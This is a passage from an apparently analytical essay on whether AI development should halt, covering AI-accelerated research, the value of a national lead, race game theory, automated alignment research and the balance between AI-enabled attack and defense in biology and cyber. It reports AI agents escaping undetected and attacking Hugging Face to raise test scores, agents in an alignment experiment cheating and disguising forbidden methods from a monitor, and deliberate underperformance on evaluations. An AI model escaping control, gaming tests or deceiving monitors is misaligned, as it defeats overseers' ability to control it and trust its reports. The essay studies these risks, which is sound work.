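People outside the company had much less evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

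Outsiders still can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responds by accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

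This episode supports both sides. A company wrote down a threshold and gave independent investigators unusual access, yet well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. That is a bad sign for any plan to stop just short of a much vaguer line. But METR found the acceleration when the pace had roughly doubled and people were still running the research, which is about when a gradualist would hope to notice.

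### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

A doubling of pace could be a one-time gain or, more worryingly, the start of the feedback loop behind most predictions of a fast takeoff. People call this loop recursive self-improvement. In a July note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's team explain that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. Their paper examines the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed.

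Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than one:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × gain in index points from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the gain from better algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. To cross the threshold, each extra point of capability then has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

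Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in model score has so far made engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

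METR's November figures make this less reassuring. A gain of 15% per point over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold speedup. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated their own speedup at around twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The internal model is presumably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain over the whole period is probably still below 15% per point. But the most recent gain could be above that threshold. Taken literally, the doubling since Mythos 5 would exceed it if the internal model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

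Staff reported a twelvefold gain, while measured progress went only about twice as fast. I would not take the twelvefold figure literally, because it came from informal polls and interviews, and speeding up a researcher's tasks does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. METR (2026) worked through an example in another note from July. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, then under one standard economic model each researcher's total output rises to the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its previous level. Even that gain does not translate directly into faster progress, since experiments still need chips.

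In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is much more skeptical. He estimated in September that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. As Noahpinion summarizes his case, AI can still automate only short chunks of research, each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, and there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's assessment has badly weakened the last point, at least for one company. It does not refute the other two, although METR did not find significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Naam says he could be wrong.

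There was already some public evidence of faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress can speed up because people have a good idea, without any feedback loop.

Theory allows for much faster growth than anyone has measured. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth became explosive within six years with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The result depends on that full automation, and McCandlish reads METR as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

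I think AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. That makes a takeoff lasting a few years a serious possibility, but it isn't enough to make one lasting a few months the default expectation. Noahpinion points out that the difference between years and months may matter less than people think. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

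### The Hugging Face incident

None of this shows whether a very capable AI would try to escape human control. The best-known evidence from present systems is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* adds that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, that nobody detected their escape, and that they were trying to get better test scores.

This supports MIRI's claim about goals. OpenAI presumably wanted its agents to do well on the test by doing the work, but the agents pursued the score by other means. This also counts against any plan that relies on developers noticing trouble immediately.

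The attack is much weaker evidence about permanent loss of control. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise, and argues that ordinary safeguards or a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," he writes. Marcus is right that these conditions helped the agents. I find this less comforting than he does, because I would expect developers in a hurry to leave out ordinary safeguards.

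The incident also does little to settle whether the worst failures will come too late to fix. Gradualists expect AI systems to misbehave while they are still weak enough for people to stop them. MIRI also expects today's systems to misbehave, but says the unrecoverable failures will come later. It would be more informative to see whether OpenAI's fixes hold for stronger models in situations the fixes were not designed for.

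## What a lead is worth

If people can still learn to control very capable AI, it matters who reaches superintelligence first, and by how much. A country or company can use a lead in three ways. It can stop development for some months to study its systems and make them safer before a rival overtakes it. It can use better AI to gain power over rivals, through weapons, science or economic growth. And while nobody else can match its systems, it can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to terrorists and hostile states.

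These uses compete, because a developer that devotes its whole lead to safety ends up level with its rival and has no advantage left to turn into power.

Advocates of a halt think a lead is worth little for any of these purposes. They argue that it gives too little time to solve a problem that may take decades, that the power it brings is worthless if the winner loses control of its own AI, and that it won't stop capabilities from spreading if rivals can steal the model.

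Barnett and Scher also doubt that a winner who kept control of its AI could turn a lead into dominance. Superintelligence might not stop a nuclear power from striking back. Rivals might sabotage the project before it finished. The winning government might refuse to use the system for fear of abusing it, or find that securing the world required measures too invasive for the public to accept. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would bring world domination, but many governments would be satisfied if it kept others from dominating them.

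Barnett and Scher worry about the theft of algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. Someone who copies the weights gets a finished model at once, however long it took to build. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes another route, distillation, in which a developer opens accounts on a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. But a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model at scale, and enough skill to build the next one. Theft therefore does more damage to a government that wants to keep a capability from everyone else than to one that wants to stay ahead in research.

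### How far ahead the United States is

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. That is only the time the nearest Chinese company would need to reach the American frontier. They add that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

Later measurements are close to theirs. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at "several months or more".

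There are signs that the gap has narrowed. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's AI Index. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's own published results and found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to choose tests that favor their products, and a gap of 2.7% can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

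American officials describe a wider gap. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially". He could be right even if the public scores are accurate, because American companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. Barnett and Scher point out that scores can also overstate the gap, since a developer can make its model underperform on purpose. Six months is still a reasonable working estimate, give or take several months.

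The right measure for keeping capabilities out of terrorists' hands is how soon anyone can download an equivalent model, not the lead over China. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. That leaves very little time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

A lead in months is different from a lead in capability. If AI progress doubles in speed and the follower stays six months behind, the follower is twice as far behind in capability, but the leader still has only six months for safety work. Some fast-takeoff forecasts fit a century of technological progress into four years. At that speed, six months would equal more than twelve years of progress at the old rate. A fast takeoff could therefore make a short lead a much greater source of power without making it any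 more useful for safety.

### How much safety six months buys

A simple formula shows what people are disagreeing about. Suppose that a developer who built superintelligence today would face a 90% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research steadily reduces the risk:

risk = 0.9 × exp(−L/T)

L is the lead time spent on safety. T, the time scale of alignment progress, is how long researchers need to cut the remaining risk to about 37% of what it was. The numbers are invented, but they help compare a pessimist, who thinks T is 20 years, with an optimist, who thinks it is one year.

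| Lead spent on safety | Risk if T = 1 year | Risk if T = 5 years | Risk if T = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64% | 84% | 89% |
| 6 months | 55% | 81% | 88% |
| 14 months | 28% | 71% | 85% |
| 10 years | Below 0.01% | 12% | 55% |

A six-month lead lowers the risk from 90% to about 88% for the pessimist and to about 55% for the optimist. The first three rows cover the whole range of leads that Epoch AI measured, but the pessimist's risk differs by only about four percentage points between the shortest and the longest. Better estimates of the gap with China will therefore not change the pessimist's mind, since the pessimist and the optimist disagree largely about T.

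Even the optimist needs a lead of about 26 months to bring the risk down from 90% to 10%, nearly twice the longest lead that Epoch AI found. The pessimist needs about 44 years. Many people who want to race would reject the 90% starting risk. If the risk starts at 20% and T is one year, a six-month lead brings it down to 12%, which is a real improvement but still above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

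The formula treats all months as equally useful, which they probably aren't. Researchers may learn far more from a system that is nearly superintelligent than from today's models, so a developer would want to save its lead until then. By that point, the lead might be gone or competitive pressure might make it impossible to stop. The formula also assumes that research eventually removes all the risk, but research can't do that if some failures stay hidden until it is too late.

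### The case for staying ahead

The two best-known arguments for a lead date from 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable American lead would leave a margin for safety that a close race would not. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain the advantage by building quickly and restricting rivals' access to chips, then share the benefits to persuade more countries to join. Amodei has since called for pacing frontier development, but his earlier argument still has many supporters.

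A lead is useful because it doesn't depend on an adversary's cooperation. If a global halt is politically impossible, somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and it is better for a cautious developer to get there with a six-month lead than with none. A lead also keeps other options open. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest that the United States could halt at home first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt. Because halting first would be a sacrifice, it would also show that the US government took the danger seriously. With no lead, they write, the United States would probably have to coordinate a simultaneous pause with China.

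A more ambitious plan is for an American national project to shut down its competitors and then take as many years over alignment as it likes. This would answer the objection that six months is too short, but the plan is circular. The project would need to control an AI strong enough to overpower everyone else before it had time to learn how to control one.

Barnett and Scher, who oppose the plan, mention that the project might avoid this by aiming for one specific strategic capability and keeping its AI well short of superintelligence. For example, AI workers that can replace people in ordinary jobs might give a country a large economic advantage, which it might then convert into stable control. This seems safer than racing to superintelligence, but it is slow, and a rival that got similar AI workers a few months later would have time to respond.

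### Handing the research to AI

Supporters of a lead could also make six months more useful by using AI to do the alignment research, which might make T much shorter. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for this purpose and later disbanded it. Automated alignment research is now a focus of one of Anthropic's teams.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that part of this work is possible. Two of the three researchers list Anthropic as an affiliation. The team chose ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is when a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about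 30 minutes on a single high-end chip, and shared the result with the other agents. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test would score one half. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so an agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model, and they never saw the test examples.

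The agents improved all ten behaviors, and the improvement also showed up on an extra test for each behavior, which the agents didn't know existed. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced bad behavior in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

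For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the people $150 an hour.

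Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. The fairest conclusion is that agents can search through many plausible methods much more cheaply than people can.

A smaller trial came closer to what a leading developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

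The hardest parts of alignment may not have tests. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people struggle to check, and they did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may appear only during work lasting days, which would make each experiment slow. As another invented example, suppose 60 points of the 90% risk come from failures that tests can detect and 30 points from failures that they can't. Suppose also that automation cuts T to one month for the detectable failures and leaves it at 20 years for the others. Six months then reduces the total risk to about 29%, far below the 88% without automation, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from failures that tests can't detect.

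Scher and colleagues had already argued against plans of this kind in 2025. They said that early human-level AI might not be able to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly, and that a more capable AI would be more likely to solve them but also more dangerous to use. The AI would also have to be trustworthy, or controlled well enough that people could get useful work from it anyway. They allowed that such a plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but called it an irresponsible gamble.

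The 2026 experiment weakens their point about ability, at least for failures that researchers can already measure. It provides less evidence about trust. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported as winners came from cheating. That is encouraging, although they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The main monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots.

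Even honest automated researchers might not make a lead more valuable, because the rival will have them too. Suppose AI lets the rival close the gap twice as fast but speeds up alignment research by only half. The optimist's six-month lead shrinks to three months, T falls from a year to eight months, and the risk after spending the lead on safety is about 62%, up from 55%. Chen and colleagues take this possibility seriously, because it is easier to get quick feedback on a model's capabilities than on its safety.

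### Why rivals race, and when they might stop

So far we have assumed that the rival keeps going at its own pace. In practice, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and game theory is a way of working out which combinations of choices are stable.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. When the teams know each other's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits the precautions it can take. If full precautions would slow the leader by twice its lead, it takes half of them when losing is as bad as disaster. When losing is only half as bad, the leader can take full precautions, because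 the follower has less reason to gamble on catching up.

In that model, a lead and a less hostile rival both increase safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in the same model, knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. Two teams that discover they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

Roussel and colleagues built a new game to find out when a moratorium would serve a country's own interest. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement against superintelligence. In the game, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.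 The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

If two equal states both pause, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, each has an even chance of a safe victory and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but it runs the 15% risk of losing control. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.69 − 0.12C. This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so the pause holds if both governments think losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

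Pausing while the other side races is much harder to justify. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues give general formulas for both thresholds. Write r for the risk taken by racing, q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ for technological uncertainty. A state prefers to pause when:

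- the rival pauses and C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1
- the rival races and C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds when r is 15%. In the last two rows, one state leads by 0.1 on the game's capability scale, which gives it a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Situation | C needed to keep a joint pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
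|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, for the state ahead | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, for the state behind | 2.8 | 13.4 |

A lead makes the state in front more willing to pause and the state behind less willing. A joint pause needs both states to be willing, so in this game it is easiest to keep when neither is ahead. This is a problem for the idea that the United States should extend its lead before negotiating, because a larger lead would give China more to gain from cheating. It also suggests that a shrinking gap might help the case for an agreement, even though it leaves less time for safety if no agreement is reached.

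Over a wide range of costs, both the joint pause and the race are stable. With equal states and C at 5, for example, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise race. Roussel and colleagues call this a world of trust. Diplomacy can make a difference there, but when C is below 1.6, no amount of trust would stop the race.

The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. The game assumes that a racer who takes more risk also goes faster. If the risk of racing rises from 15% to 50%, the C needed to pause alone jumps from 8.9 to about 73, so greater danger makes racing more attractive. If the extra risk brings no extra speed, that threshold drops to about 0.7. The game also assumes that a pause makes the eventual winner perfectly safe, which favors pausing but might not be achievable even with decades of research. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, such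 as a single round of play, only two states, and no option to continue with more safety, as under pacing. Each state must also know whether the other has really paused, and monitoring has its own costs.

The more robust lesson is that a government's choice depends on whether it believes the danger is real and whether it believes its rival is racing. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry, according to Euronews (2026). But in another clip from the Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

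It is less clear that China is in the same race. Brookings says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, though the military also wants better AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American picture of a race may misrepresent China's priorities. Roussel and colleagues note, however, that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Beijing has not stopped Alibaba from pursuing that goal, though it may not share it.

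In the game, the United States needs a much greater fear of catastrophe to justify a pause if China's government would race than if it would be content to pause too. A domestic halt of the kind Barnett and Scher describe would help show which is true, but the United States would lose some or all of its lead of about six months.

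## Can defense keep up with AI-enabled attack?

The fifth premise in the case for a halt is that defenses against AI-enabled attacks will not be enough. These defenses could include helping hospitals fix their software faster or preparing to make vaccines more quickly, which a government can try even if it expects its rivals to keep racing.

### What the balance measures

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the offense–defense balance by comparing how much each side has to invest to win. To make this exact, fix a level of safety, such as a 1% chance that an attack on a hospital's network succeeds. If the attacker spends A, and the hospital has to spend D to stay at that level, then

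balance = D / A

A balance of 10 means the hospital must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. AI shifts the balance toward attack if it cuts the attacker's costs by a larger proportion than the defender's. Attackers don't always win when the balance is high, because defenders may have far more money.

The balance between attack and defense varies by domain. Engineers can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

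Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides spend little, and defenders when both spend a lot. In a program full of flaws, for example, a little searching gives an attacker a way in, but after enough searching, the defenders may have repaired almost every flaw that anyone could find.

An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, but usually has to take many steps after that, and defenders can notice any of them. If an attack takes 30 steps and each has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 21% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 91%, which is why cheap, tireless AI attackers are worrying. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a defender who catches the first one can prepare for the next.

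The balance between attack and defense also depends on who adopts AI first. Attackers may use AI long before poorly funded organizations with old computer systems can use it to defend themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this point to countries whose defenders can't get frontier models because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export controls. Restricting the spread of frontier models can therefore leave an ally less safe.

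### MIRI's argument in three steps

Scher and colleagues begin with technologies that favor attack over defense. They name biological weapons as a possible example, because using one may be fairly cheap while defending against it may be infeasible.

The argument's second step concerns technologies where defense wins in the end. AI may eventually be able to secure all critical software, but it will probably be able to attack that software before it has finished securing it.

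The third step is about superintelligence, which might create new kinds of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against.

Barnett and Scher argue that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, some will reach terrorists who don't mind dying and won't be deterred by threats of retaliation. Defenses would then have to stop attacks in every relevant domain, because one gap could be enough for an attack to succeed. Barnett and Scher therefore doubt that defensive acceleration, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies, can secure the world, though they concede that it may avoid some risks.

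### How much follows from "at least one"

At least one technology that is impossible to defend against plausibly exists. If superintelligence produced 50 powerful new technologies, and each had an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one such technology.

But a technology that can't be defended against won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet the world has survived this threat since the Cold War because bomb material is hard to make and governments with bombs fear retaliation. MIRI's argument depends on a technology that is also easy to get and hard to control. If only one in ten of the technologies that can't be defended against meets that description, the chance of at least one among the 50 falls to about 22%, which is still alarming but far from overwhelmingly likely.

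Governments might also control a specific dangerous technology without stopping AI. Barnett and Scher themselves mention that monitoring DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, could reduce some biological risks with little burden. This works only if governments recognize the danger in time and the technology depends on something they can monitor. A new method of manipulating people through conversation might not meet the second condition.

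The third step is much weaker for AI below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues present nanotechnology and manipulation as things that superintelligence might make possible, but the halt they propose would stop far weaker systems. Human scientists using weaker AI might also discover something that can't be defended against. But given enough time, so might scientists without AI, and few people would stop all science for that reason. AI makes the problem worse by leaving less time between a discovery and its spread. Below superintelligence, then, the third step depends on fast progress, and the argument rests mostly on the first two steps, which can be checked against evidence.

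### Biology: a trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory methods.

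Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. When they pooled the results afterward, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

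The failure to find a difference on the core tasks is weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners using those models.

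Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. They may have needed to see what to do with their hands, which a better text answer would not have shown them.

Other assessments sound more worrying. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that frontier models have far surpassed people with PhDs at answering its test questions about biology and experiment design. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology went further, saying in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, though it gave no figures. The claim could be consistent with the trial, since AI might help people through individual steps without getting many of them to the end.

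The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. Trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer, might gain more from AI than beginners.

None of this evidence measures defense, yet MIRI's claim about biological weapons depends at least as much on how slowly societies detect and contain an outbreak as on how much AI helps the attacker. The claim is plausible, but the trial doesn't show that AI has already shifted the balance very far toward attackers.

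### Cyber: what attackers can do

Evidence about cyberattack has changed much faster. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two models tested that spring then exceeded both trends.

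In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. A later version did so in six of ten. But the network was weakly protected and nobody was defending it.

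AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

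Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defense agency, said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

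But Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

These tests show that attack has become much cheaper, but not whether attackers or defenders have gained the advantage, because the defenders weren't using the same models. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a fairer comparison, in which AI agents attacked and defended in live hacking competitions. When the defenders had to keep their services running, as a real company would, the two sides' success rates showed no statistically significant difference. That counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, but it doesn't prove that the sides were equal.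 The agents also predate the models that did so well in 2026.

### Cyber: how fast defenders can repair

In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted across 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Suppose there were 100 flaws and an attacker later used the same system to find the same 77. The defenders would have repaired 61 of them, but 16 would still be open, and the attacker might need only one.

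In two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to find and fix several real faults in a test version of their own research platform, including one that nobody had discovered before. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* is optimistic enough to discuss how organizations can "retain a defender advantage" by using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond automatically.

A software fix protects an organization only after someone installs it. By late 2025, organizations sometimes had only days to deal with a flaw after it was disclosed, and Haigh now advises them to do so within hours. Hospitals and some other organizations tend to be slow to install fixes, partly because they can't easily interrupt the services that depend on their computers.

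Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders some warning if they can use the closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

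Whether that is enough time depends on the slowest organizations. If the number of vulnerable organizations halves every two months, 25% are still exposed after four months. If it halves every six months, 63% are still exposed after four months. By then, the next frontier model may have found new flaws in the organizations that thought they had finished.

This is good evidence for MIRI's second step. Attackers will probably be able to exploit flaws faster than many defenders can repair them for a period, which may already have begun. But the damage could be severe without threatening humanity's survival, as Scher and colleagues accept. The evidence supports giving defenders early access to new models more directly than it supports a halt, which would also withhold better repair tools from them. Early access has a risk too, because anyone a developer trusts to find flaws could also exploit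 them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that many capabilities are useful for both attack and defense.

### When the attacker is a superintelligence

So far the attackers have been people using AI, or models following a tester's instructions. Using the ratio D / A means assuming that attacker and defender are separate, each with its own budget and tools. That may not be true if the attacker is a misaligned superintelligence. A company might rely on the same AI to patch its software and watch for intruders. The AI would then already have the access that a human attacker has to work for, and spending more on AI defense could strengthen the attacker.

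A superintelligence could also attack whichever domain people defend worst, including one they haven't thought of. Human attackers do this too, but defenders usually understand their methods well enough to learn from a failed attack. Nobody knows whether defenders could do the same against an opponent much more capable than any of them.

Defenses might still help against a misaligned AI that is only somewhat more capable than people. It would need computers, money and probably human helpers, and well-protected networks and banks would make these harder to get. Barnett and Scher accept that defenses that worked in every relevant domain might limit the harm from loss of control as well as misuse. With a slow takeoff, good defenses could also expose an AI's bad goals while people still had time to act. No one knows how far this protection extends, and neither the biology trial nor Zero Energy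 tested it.

### What would show that defense has the advantage

A good cybersecurity experiment would use the same model to attack and defend a hardened network, give both sides equal budgets, and include a human security team. Researchers would repeat it with each new model. If attackers succeeded less often as the models improved, that would be strong evidence that AI favors defense. Evidence from real networks would matter even more. To support the same conclusion, serious break-ins would need to become rarer after anyone could download an Astra-level model. That decline would have to include slow, badly funded organizations, because attackers can seek those out.

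Assessing the biological threat requires evidence about both attack and defense. A larger trial of current models that includes both trained biologists and beginners could show whether AI still gives attackers only modest help. Showing that defense is strong would require DNA manufacturers to reliably refuse dangerous orders from undercover testers, and health authorities to demonstrate in realistic exercises that they can detect and contain an unfamiliar disease before it spreads widely.

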